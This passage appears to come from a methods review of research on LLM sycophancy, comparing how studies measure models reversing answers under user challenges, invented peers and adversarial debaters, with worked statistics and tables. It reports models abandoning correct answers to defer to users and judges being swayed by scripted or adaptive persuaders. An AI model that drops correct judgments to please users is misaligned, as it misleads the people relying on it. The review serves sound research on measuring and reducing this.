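### Differences hidden in the wording of a prompt

A comparison can't isolate the effect of a feature if the two conditions also differ in something else. *SycEval* found a higher rate for challenges sent before the model's answer than for those sent after it, but some of the earlier challenges also named an alternative where the later ones did not. Gupta and colleagues tested the missing condition, a challenge that came after the model's answer and named an alternative, on three small open models.

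They sampled 20 replies per item and measured the follow rate, the share of replies whose final answer matched the one assigned to the user. Comparing the two later challenges shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing the two that name an answer shows the effect of timing. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Naming an answer | Challenging before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
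| Qwen2.5 3B | Multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five rows, the earlier challenge had less effect than the later one when both named an answer, the opposite of the original finding. The original comparison was mistaken because it combined the effects of naming an answer and of timing. In the free-form result for Llama, for example, it gives +12.4 points for the earlier challenge, which is the sum of +26.8 for naming and −14.4 for timing.

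In the free-form data, naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points for Llama at the two weaker strengths, but only 5.9 and 4.3 points at the two stronger ones, where the original message already named an answer. This is the pattern we would expect if naming an answer caused the effect. These results don't establish how much of *SycEval*'s own gap came from naming, since that study pooled all four strengths and tested larger commercial models.

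The measured effect of naming an answer depends partly on the outcome chosen. A model that abandons its answer without hearing an alternative can switch to any of the remaining options, and only one of them counts as following the user. On the multiple-choice items that Llama first got right, it gave up its answer in 29.3% of replies when the challenge named no answer and in 59.2% when the challenge named one, a gap of 30 points. Its overall follow rates imply that it switched to the user's answer in only about 12% and 58% of replies, respectively, a gap of 46 points. A reversal rate would therefore show a smaller effect than the follow rate does.

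The position of a formatting instruction also matters. Researchers often tell a model to reply with a single letter so that a program can read the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the challenge to the original question. On the same 36 items, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5 3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3 4B. The difference between the models ($p = 0.0059$) remains significant after correction for the study's six main tests, but not after correction for all 41 comparisons. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions.

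A free-form experiment controlled for wording by moving an identical sentence between positions. The follow rate fell by 5.1 points for Llama and barely changed for Qwen3 4B (+0.7), so the evidence for an effect of position is weaker than the evidence for an effect of naming. In practice, a control that deletes the whole challenge message also removes any formatting instruction inside it. Huang and Zhang avoid this by keeping the request for an answer identical in both conditions.

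### How much small edits change a verdict

Some researchers change the description of the case instead of challenging the verdict, to measure how much a judgment moves when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 dilemmas collected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assigned blame in the original dilemmas and in edited versions.

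Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this largely within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency, because repeated runs on unedited text disagreed for 4% to 13% of dilemmas, depending on the model. However, the two figures are not directly comparable. A dilemma counts as inconsistent if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas the 7.5% comes from comparing one new verdict with the majority of the three, which gives fewer chances to disagree.

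If a model gives its less common verdict 5% of the time, three runs will disagree on about 14% of items, but a fourth run will differ from the majority on only about 6%. With two possible verdicts, the second rate is always between a third and two thirds of the first. The average inconsistency of 8.3% therefore suggests that noise alone would change roughly 3% to 6% of verdicts, so small edits probably do change some verdicts. For GPT-4.1, the conclusion holds without this adjustment, since edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts and three identical runs disagreed on 3.9%.

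Short additions designed to shift the blame, such as a report that other people sided with the narrator, changed 10.8% of verdicts, about 3 points more than the trivial edits. A sentence reporting that others blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. A sentence in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points, although it was meant to shift blame away from the narrator. A reversal rate alone would not show that this sentence backfired, because it doesn't record the direction of the changes.

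Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Changes to the instructions had similar or larger effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that sets general rules, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions changed 55.0%, but this figure includes classification errors because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66% of a test sample.

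The figures for instructions also come from a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, which was the most stable kind. The sample therefore had a larger share of fragile verdicts, which explains some of the gap between changing the story and changing the instructions. Still, if the prompts for a challenge and its control differ in layout, the layout alone could plausibly produce a difference as large as the effects many studies report.

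### Showing both answers at once

The controls described so far remove the challenge or hold the prompt around it fixed. Kim and Khashabi's control keeps the counterargument but removes the user, presenting the two answers side by side. On average, the eight models chose the rival answer 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison and 56.1% of the time when a user presented it as a reply. The difference of 12.5 percentage points estimates how much the conversation adds to the argument's effect.

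The difference between replies and side-by-side comparisons varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the rival answer in 86.0% of replies to a user and 56.5% of side-by-side comparisons, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 36.5% and 31.7%. GPT-4o mini chose the rival answer less often in reply to a user (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%), so a reversal rate would understate how persuasive the arguments were to that model.

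The side-by-side prompt is a less exact control than deleting a line. It asks for the more accurate of two responses, while the reply asks for a final answer to the original question and leaves other options open. The order of the two responses might also matter. The 12.5 points therefore reflect the whole change from comparing two answers to defending one, and don't isolate the effect of deference to a user.

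Even among replies from a user, presentation made a large difference. Kim and Khashabi tested two challenges that named the rival answer and gave no reasons. Models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time when the message formally asked them to assess it, and 84.5% when the user simply asserted it. When the formal message included full written reasoning, they adopted it 56.1% of the time. Reasons therefore added 32 percentage points within the formal style, but a study that compared the formal message with reasons to the bare assertion would find that giving reasons reduces persuasion.

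## Studies that score reversals against a correct answer

A model that never changes its verdict has a reversal rate of zero, but it also keeps all its mistakes. When the items have known answers, researchers can distinguish this firmness from good judgment by measuring how often the model reverses correct first answers (the harmful rate) and how often it reverses incorrect ones (the beneficial rate). A good model has a low harmful rate and a high beneficial rate.

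### Misleading and corrective challenges

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD around these two rates. Its multiple-choice questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional and academic knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, a benchmark of safety questions. Nine models answered each question. A model that got it right then received three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer, and a model that got it wrong received three arguing for the right one. The messages came in seven versions. One only asserted the answer, and the other six added an appeal, such as to evidence, experts or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again, but they left this check out of the rest of the conversation.

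DuET-PD calls the harmful rate after $n$ messages NEG-Flip@$n$ and the beneficial rate POS-Flip@$n$. It also gives accuracy over all the items, including those that received no challenge because they were in the other group. If $A_0$ is the share of first answers that were right,

$$\text{NEG-Acc@}n = A_0\,(1 - \text{NEG-Flip@}n),$$

$$\text{POS-Acc@}n = A_0 + (1 - A_0)\,\text{POS-Flip@}n.$$

GPT-4o kept about half of its right answers on MMLU-Pro after three misleading messages. It started with an accuracy of 55.85% and gave up 51.08% of its right answers, which left it with an accuracy of 27.32% ($0.5585 \times (1 - 0.5108) = 0.2732$). That headline figure is a share of all the questions, so it is easy to misread as the share of right answers that GPT-4o kept.

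The table gives both rates after three messages, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Knowledge, harmful | Knowledge, beneficial | Safety, harmful | Safety, beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Mean of all nine | 79.3% | 93.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

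Llama 3.1 had the highest beneficial rate on knowledge questions, but only because it accepted nearly everything the user said. Its accuracy was 99% after the corrective messages and 1% after the misleading ones. GPT-4o, by contrast, rarely gave up a right answer on safety questions, but it corrected only about a quarter of its wrong ones. Five of the seven open models gave up right answers on safety questions more readily than wrong ones.

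DuET-PD has no neutral follow-up, so these are raw rates, but its version that only repeats the target answer is a useful comparison for the appeals. For the two OpenAI models, adding evidence raised the beneficial rate by 7.7 percentage points and the harmful rate by 8.7 compared with repetition alone, so it made them easier to persuade but no better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

### The harmful share of all reversals

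Some papers report the share of all reversals that were harmful, which differs from the harmful rate. When Dutta and Moharir always argued against a judge's first verdict, the judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that had matched the human preference and 54% of those that had not, so they were more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a right one. Yet 64% of all the reversals moved away from the response that people had preferred, which on its own would suggest that the judges were bad at deciding when to yield.

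The 64% comes from the number of right verdicts available to lose. If $a$ is the share of first verdicts that were right, $h$ the harmful rate and $b$ the beneficial rate, the harmful share of reversals on two-option items is

$$H = \frac{a h}{a h + (1-a) b} = \frac{0.68 \times 0.45}{0.68 \times 0.45 + 0.32 \times 0.54} = \frac{0.306}{0.479} \approx 64\%.$$

If a judge reversed right and wrong verdicts equally often, $h$ and $b$ would cancel and $H$ would equal $a$. A judge with 68% of its verdicts right would then have a harmful share of 68%, even though it handled good challenges no worse than bad ones. The observed 64% is slightly better. The next table keeps the two reversal rates at 45% and 54% and changes only the starting accuracy.

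| First verdicts right | Harmful share of reversals | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 68% | 64% | 55% |
| 90% | 88% | 55% |

The same tendency to reverse looks mostly beneficial in a weak judge and mostly harmful in a strong one. The challenges still did real harm in Dutta and Moharir's study, where agreement with people fell from 68% to about 55% (last column). A judge that started at 30% would have agreed with people more often after the same challenges.

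To avoid this confusion, a paper has to report how many first answers were right, how many were wrong, and how many of each the model reversed. It should also say which answer the challenge argued for. If there are more than two options, it should count wrong answers that changed to the right one separately from those that changed to another wrong one. With the same counts for the control condition, readers can calculate an excess reversal rate for each group. The paper should also report the number of unlabelled items, since human preferences were available for only 86 of Dutta and Moharir's 100 pairs, for example.

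### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right in one experiment. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. In a baseline condition with divided peers, the two rates were 15.6% and 32.7%. Unanimous peers thus raised the rate of abandoning right answers by 47.3 percentage points and the rate of correcting wrong ones by 18.8. The claim in the paper's title is based on the difference between these increases.

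Of the 28.5-point gap between the two increases, 17.1 points come from the difference between the baseline rates and 11.4 from the difference between the rates in the unanimous conditions. The baseline favored the right answer, because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. This probably lowered the baseline harmful rate and raised the baseline beneficial rate.

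Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers (the harmful rate) and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones (the beneficial rate). The harmful rate rose more than twice as far, since it rose from 4.1%, whereas the beneficial rate started at 55.6%. The paper's title is too general, because Mistral 7B's beneficial rate rose further than its harmful rate (15.5 points compared with 9.6), and all nine models in DuET-PD accepted corrections on knowledge questions more often than misleading claims.

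Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how many it corrects. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong changed to match it, and neither rate counts these changes.

Some right answers are also lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, estimate how common these are in a study of 23 open models that saw scripted answers from peers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, the models averaged 36.9% correct. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then

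$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.369,$$

which makes $k$ about 16%. The other 21 points are guesses, or about 57% of all the right answers. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that had survived a challenge from one wrong peer. Four unanimous wrong peers won over 34.4% of those answers and 84.0% of the rest. The 34.4% is probably too low as an estimate for answers the models knew, because the filter also removes known answers that a model gives up easily.

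Huang and Zhang controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong first answers to the same version of a problem. In their two-counter arithmetic task, a model often gives both. They subtracted the reversal rate of the right answers from that of the wrong ones. They then averaged the result over versions the model usually got right and versions it usually got wrong, so that the model's tendency to return to its usual answer would largely cancel out.

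After a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than its right ones (95% interval 35.4 to 64.8), while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its wrong answers 16.5 points less often (7.5 to 24.7). Visible working in the replies may explain the difference. Sonnet wrote out intermediate values in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six challenges that contained no insult. Between 85% and 94% of those worked replies ended with the right verdict. Most of Haiku's excess reversals came in replies with no visible working, and 98% of such replies to the contrary opinion reversed the verdict.

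However, written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet a first answer with a full derivation that contained one deliberate error. The two challenges that only disputed the answer then produced 29 to 41 points less excess reversal than when the first answer was the wrong value alone. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies to these challenges, but abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%.

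### Whether firmness costs openness to correction

Developers can train or instruct a model to give up fewer right answers. Several studies find that the model then corrects fewer wrong ones, but their results differ on whether this can be avoided.

Hussain and Nielbo call the share of right answers kept "resistance" and the share of wrong answers corrected "receptivity". The most effective earlier method they tested was a prompt called Reflection. On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, it raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. They plotted average resistance against average receptivity for five such prompts and for no intervention, and the six points lay close to a downward-sloping line on each of three benchmarks. Six points are few, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two benchmarks.

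Their explanation is that right and wrong peers look identical because both state an answer without evidence. An instruction can therefore make the model lean towards its own answer or theirs, but can't help it judge which is better. Qu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models to reflect before a final answer. The harmful rate under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the beneficial rate under unanimous right peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%.

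Whether this trade-off improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model starts with 75% of its answers right and Reflection has the effects above. For every 100 questions, the prompt preserves about 5.9 right answers if the peers are always wrong ($75 \times 0.079$) and prevents about 3.8 corrections if they are always right ($25 \times 0.153$). If the peers' errors are unrelated to the model's, the prompt therefore raises accuracy only when the peers are wrong more than about 39% of the time.

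The one exception Hussain and Nielbo found was having the model reason step by step before answering. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work the answer out, mainly mathematics and physical science, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, neither changed clearly. They divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the benchmarks, which weakens the result. However, an independent rater who had only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The interval for receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points, so the gain could be very small.

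*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* varies the message according to whether the model's first answer was right. If it was right, the user objects and suggests a wrong answer without giving a reason. If it was wrong, the model receives a note with evidence for the correct answer. A model could therefore ignore the objections and accept the evidence, but training against pressure often weakened its response to both. After this training, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points. The share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, by 53.7 points when it saw the note as a reference and by 48.9 points when the user presented the note as a personal claim.

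The training reduced harmful reversals for three of the four models on all four datasets. In nine of those twelve cases, the model also became less responsive to at least one presentation of the evidence. The training backfired on the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well. Joint training on both kinds of example did better, improving all the measures in 9 of 16 cases, although some of the gains were tiny. The evidence in this study was always correct, so a model that had learned to accept any reference note would also score well.

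The paper attributes the trade-off partly to an overlap between the neurons involved in yielding to pressure and those involved in accepting evidence. On one dataset, the 50 most important neurons for each had between 32 and 45 in common. But the paper identified both sets by comparing a conversation that contained a follow-up message with one that had none, so neurons that respond to any second message would appear in both. Excluding them would require a comparison with a neutral follow-up.

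Tan and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading messages and another to resist those and accept corrective ones. Their results are the best evidence that a model can resist misleading messages without rejecting so many corrective ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge, harmful | Knowledge, beneficial | Safety, harmful | Safety, beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
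| Trained to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Trained on both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

On safety questions, the model trained on both kinds of example gave up right answers far less often than before and accepted corrections almost as often. But the training also raised the share of right first answers from 72% to 89%, which cut the number of wrong ones from about 132 to about 52. The correction rates before and after training therefore cover different sets of questions. On knowledge questions, the gain was smaller and the drawback clearer.

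A cautious system prompt also improved both rates on safety questions, lowering the harmful rate to 81.1% and raising the beneficial rate to 87.3%. This is only one model on one benchmark, and the same prompt barely changed the results on knowledge questions. Still, the safety result suggests that Hussain and Nielbo's line describes the prompts and tasks they tested rather than a general limit.

### Moral questions and doubtful labels

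All these rates depend on a correct answer key, which is hardest to assume for moral questions. Kim and Flanigan measured harmful and beneficial rates on both factual and moral questions, using challenges that cited experts or majority opinion but gave no reasons. Across nine models, the harmful rate on factual questions averaged 31.8% and the beneficial rate 40.2%. On moral questions, the averages were 37.1% and 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good challenges from bad ones on factual questions but not on moral ones.

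They summarise this by dividing the beneficial rate by the harmful rate, which gives an average ratio of 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. A small harmful rate can inflate this ratio, so it is safer to compare the two rates themselves. GPT-4o's factual ratio is 3.26 and GPT-4o mini's is 1.43, although the difference between the two rates is nearly the same for both models (14.5 and 14.9 points). Dividing the average beneficial rate on factual questions by the average harmful rate gives 1.26 instead of 1.58.

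The moral result has a more serious problem. Both rates count only challenges that argue against the model's first answer, so the labels only determine which first answers count as right. If the labels were unrelated to the models' answers, they would split the items at random, and the two groups' reversal rates would differ only by chance. The models matched 50.3% of the moral labels, which is what random labels would produce with two options. We would therefore expect nearly equal rates, like the 37.1% and 36.8% reported, even from models with excellent moral judgment.

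For the same reason, the effects of Kim and Flanigan's prompts are hard to interpret. Asking for reasoning raised both moral rates to about 51%, and telling models to judge independently of popular opinion lowered both to about 17%. If the labels were uninformative, the two rates would move together whatever effect the prompt had. Kim and Flanigan also examined items on which at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. This removes items that divide the models, but the models can still agree on an answer that differs from the label.

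Less extreme label errors also distort the rates. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels on two-option items is wrong, the errors are random and every challenge opposes the first answer. The measured rates are then

$$h' = \frac{a(1-e)\,h + (1-a)e\,b}{a(1-e) + (1-a)e},$$

$$b' = \frac{(1-a)(1-e)\,b + a e\,h}{(1-a)(1-e) + a e}.$$

The results below are for a model with 80% of its first answers right, a true harmful rate of 10% and a true beneficial rate of 40%.

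| Labels that are wrong | Measured harmful rate | Measured beneficial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 30.8% |
| 30% | 12.9% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Label errors pull the two reversal rates together, which makes a model seem worse than it is at telling when to change its answer. The beneficial rate is distorted more in this example because few of the model's answers are wrong. With 10% of the labels wrong, 8 of every 26 answers that the study counts as wrong are actually right. In real datasets, label errors probably cluster on hard or ambiguous items, so the distortion could be larger or smaller than in this example.

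### Questions with no agreed answer

Many moral and political questions have no answer key, but researchers can still compare reversals with a control and record the direction of the changes.

For a political question with positions X and Y, a study can compare how often the model switches from X to Y after an argument for Y with how often it switches from Y to X after an argument for X. A large difference is worth knowing about whichever side is right, but it doesn't prove political bias. The arguments for one side may be better, or the model's verdicts for the other side may have been less settled. The study could address the second possibility by comparing items on which the model's repeated answers were equally consistent.

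Researchers can also score reversals against the model's own usual verdict. When Huang and Zhang had a user disagree fairly confidently with verdicts that a model seldom gave, nine of ten models returned to their usual verdict 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than in the control. A plain reversal rate would count those changes as giving in to the user. Scoring against the usual verdict avoids this, but it measures only consistency, so a model that consistently gave a badly mistaken verdict would score well.

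A study can also give a model a strong and a weak argument for the same verdict to test whether the model responds to argument quality. This requires people to agree on which argument is stronger, which may be easier than agreeing on the verdict.

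## Studies that use graded measures

Graded measures record how far a challenge moves a model's judgment, whether or not the verdict changes. A reversal rate doesn't count a fall in the model's confidence in a verdict from 95% to 55%, because the verdict stays the same, but it does count a fall from 55% to 45%, which is a quarter of the size.

### How researchers obtain a graded score

The simplest graded measure is a rating instead of a verdict, such as how acceptable an action is from 0 to 10. The answer may depend on how the scale is presented, so Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected ratings of moral dilemmas using 24 forms of the question. The forms differed in the scale's range and direction, the wording, and whether the question had a positive or negative slant. Huang scored each dilemma from −1 to 1 by subtracting the average rating of one of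 its two courses of action from that of the other. The scores typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, depending on the model and its settings.

A researcher can also ask how confident the model is in its verdict. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried asking for a percentage once, asking for it several times with some randomness switched on, and asking how often the model would call a statement true if asked ten times. The last method takes little compute, but it records the model's prediction of its answers instead of counting its actual answers. *Jagged Judges* cites evidence that models overstate their confidence.

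Some models provide the probability of each possible next piece of text, so researchers can get a score without asking the model for one. Tan and colleagues recorded the probability of the model's chosen answer letter as a share of the total probability of all the options. To measure persuasion with this score, researchers have to track the same letter throughout, because a model that moves from 90% on option A to 90% on option B has reversed its verdict with no change in its confidence in the chosen answer. Many companies no longer release these probabilities, which are also harder to use with models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

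Researchers often convert a probability $p$ to log-odds:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. Log-odds therefore show movement near the ends of the scale, where a probability has little room to change. They also magnify trivial differences there, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3.

The share of repeated replies in which a model yields is a graded measure that works with any model. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per item. If a model had a 20% chance of yielding on an item, 20 replies would include no yielding only about 1% of the time, whereas taking only the most likely reply would always miss it. One random reply per item would give the right average over many items, but it couldn't distinguish a model that yields 20% of the time on every item from one that always yields on a fifth of the items and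 never on the rest.

When there are several possible answers, a researcher can compare the whole distribution of answers before and after the challenge. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, had models with invented personalities try to persuade other models and measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

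The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It doesn't show which way the answers moved, which is a serious drawback for studying persuasion. Suppose a model chooses X in 60% of draws and a challenge argues against X. If the share falls to 40%, the divergence is 0.029. If the challenge backfires and the share rises to 80%, the divergence is larger, at 0.035. The divergence is also usually above zero by chance, because two small samples from an unchanged model rarely match exactly. A control condition is therefore as necessary here as it is for a reversal rate.

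### Adjusting for room to move and for confidence

A rating of 4 on a five-point scale can rise by only one point, while a rating of 2 can rise by three. Normalized change adjusts for this by dividing each movement by the room available in that direction. For a rating that goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ on a scale from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$,

$$NC = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_1 - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0} & \text{if } s_1 > s_0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_1 - s_0}{s_0 - s_{\min}} & \text{if } s_1 < s_0, \end{cases}$$

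and it is 0 if the rating stays the same. Suppose a challenge argues for a higher rating. A model that goes from 2 to 4 scores $2/3$, or 0.67, because it covered two of the three points available. A model that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, and one that goes from 4 to 3 scores −0.33.

The adjustment can make random variation look like persuasion. Suppose half of a model's ratings go from 4 to 5 and the other half go from 5 to 4. The average rating doesn't change, but the rises score +1 and the falls only −0.25, so the average normalized change is +0.375. Subtracting the average normalized change in a control condition would remove most of this error, provided that random variation is similar in both conditions.

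Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, use confidence as a weight. In their experiment, one copy of a model explained the correct answer to a question, a second copy argued for a false answer, and a third judged which was right. The judge also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They divided the rating by 5 and multiplied it by a second measure of confidence based on token probabilities. In their example, a rating of 4 and a token-based confidence of 0.92 give $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$. With $c_i$ as this combined confidence, their rate is

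$$\frac{\sum_i c_i \, \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } i \text{ chose the false answer}]}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

They intended the rate to capture how strongly the judge believes its wrong answers, but the denominator cancels out the judge's overall level of confidence. Suppose a judge chooses the false answer in 40 of 100 debates. The rate is 40% whether its confidence is always 0.9 ($36/90$) or always 0.3 ($12/30$). The weighting raises the rate only when the judge is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

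Agarwal and Khanna also report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which is clearer. Their judges usually had higher token-based confidence when they were right, although Phi-4 14B's stated confidence stayed fairly high even when it was wrong. Agarwal and Khanna's rate isn't a reversal rate, because the judge gives no verdict before it reads the arguments, so some of its wrong choices may be mistakes it would have made without them.

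### What a cut throws away

Turning scores into verdicts discards information, and statistical theory gives an idea of how much. Suppose two groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means differ by a small amount, $\delta$ standard deviations. A researcher could compare the means, or could cut the scale at some point and compare the shares of scores above the cut. The two shares differ by about $\varphi(z)\,\delta$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. In standardised units, the sampling variance is $1/n$ for each mean and $p(1-p)/n$ for each share, where $p$ is the share above the cut. To detect the same difference with the same power, the comparison of shares needs

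$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}$$

times as many observations.

| Split produced by the cut | Observations needed, relative to comparing means |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.57 |
| 30% / 70% | 1.74 |
| 20% / 80% | 2.04 |
| 10% / 90% | 2.92 |

A comparison that needs 200 graded scores in each group would need about 314 verdicts per group if the verdicts split evenly, and about 584 if 90% of them went one way. Lopsided splits are common because models answer many items decisively.

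These multipliers are only a guide for reversal studies. Real ratings often take just a few values, and a before-and-after study compares each item with itself instead of comparing two separate groups. The multipliers also apply only to small differences. If a challenge moves scores a long way, a study can detect the effect from verdicts on a few items, and the loss matters much less.

### Equal shifts with unequal reversal rates

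Using a cutoff also makes the reversal rate depend on where the scores start. For example, two models might rate 100 actions from 0 to 100, with 50 as the line between wrong and acceptable, and a challenge might lower every rating by 15 points.

| | Ratings that start at 60 | Ratings that start at 90 | Average shift | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 40 | 60 | −15 | 40% |
| **Model B** | 10 | 90 | −15 | 10% |

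Only the ratings that start at 60 cross the cutoff. The challenge moved both models' ratings by the same amount, but model A had more ratings near the cutoff, so a researcher who had only the reversal rates would conclude that it was four times as easy to persuade. This could partly explain the larger effects that Huang and Zhang found on boundary items.

Huang separates the size of a push from the starting position by fitting a curve to verdicts and ratings together. The probability of endorsing a course of action is

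$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's score from the ratings, $m$ is the strength of the push from the question's form, and $s$ is how gradually the verdict changes near the tie. The plus and minus signs stand for two forms of the question that push in opposite directions.

Suppose $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. If $\theta$ is 0.1, changing the form lowers the probability of endorsement from 95% to 27%. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the same change lowers it from almost 100% to 99.8%. A model whose scores were all this high would seem unaffected by the form of the question, although $m$ is the same. Huang calls this saturation. The main argument for using log-odds to compare models is that the difference between the two forms in log-odds is $2m/s$, or 4, in both cases.

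Huang fitted the curve to differences in question form, but the same approach would work for differences between a challenge and its control. It would still estimate $m$ poorly in a study with no items near the tie, because items near the tie supply most of the information about $m$.

### Verdicts and ratings on the same items

*Jagged Judges*, the study from Meta, is the largest direct comparison of two-way verdicts and ratings from 1 to 5. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on six datasets about safety, toxicity, AI-written text and political responses. The political dataset had two sets of grading instructions, so there were seven kinds of judgment. The models made each kind on both scales, for a total of 14 tasks. Most tasks had 100 items, and the political ones had 50 pairs of prompts.

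Before challenging the judges, the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over these three tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its judgments. The researchers then used four scripted challenges: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and a claim that other reviewers disagreed. Each was repeated for up to ten turns. A fifth condition mixed the four, and in a sixth another model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 reversed 32% of its judgments and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed 7%.

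The table gives reversal rates averaged over the judges and datasets.

| Challenge | Verdicts, turn 1 | Ratings, turn 1 | Verdicts, turn 10 | Ratings, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 6.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 8.5% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
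| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 10.2% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline reversal rates for the adaptive persuader are higher, with averages from 62% to 91% across the 14 tasks. A judgment counts as reversed here if any of three persuader models reversed it, so each judgment had three chances to change.

After one turn, verdicts reversed 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as ratings under every challenge except mild doubt, where ratings hardly ever reversed. After ten turns, the ratio was 1.1 to 2.4. The paper concludes that verdicts tend to change immediately or never, while ratings drift over several turns.

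The definition of a reversal makes this comparison hard to interpret. A rating counts as reversed only if it moves by at least two places. The paper treats such a move as equivalent to crossing the midpoint unless the rating starts there, but a move from 5 to 3 covers two places without crossing it. A move from 3 to 2 doesn't count, though the same judge might well have changed its verdict with only two options.

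To see how much the threshold matters, suppose a judge's underlying scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its verdict depends on which side of 0.5 the score falls, and its rating depends on which of five equal bands the score is in. Each challenge moves every score by the same amount towards the opposite side of 0.5.
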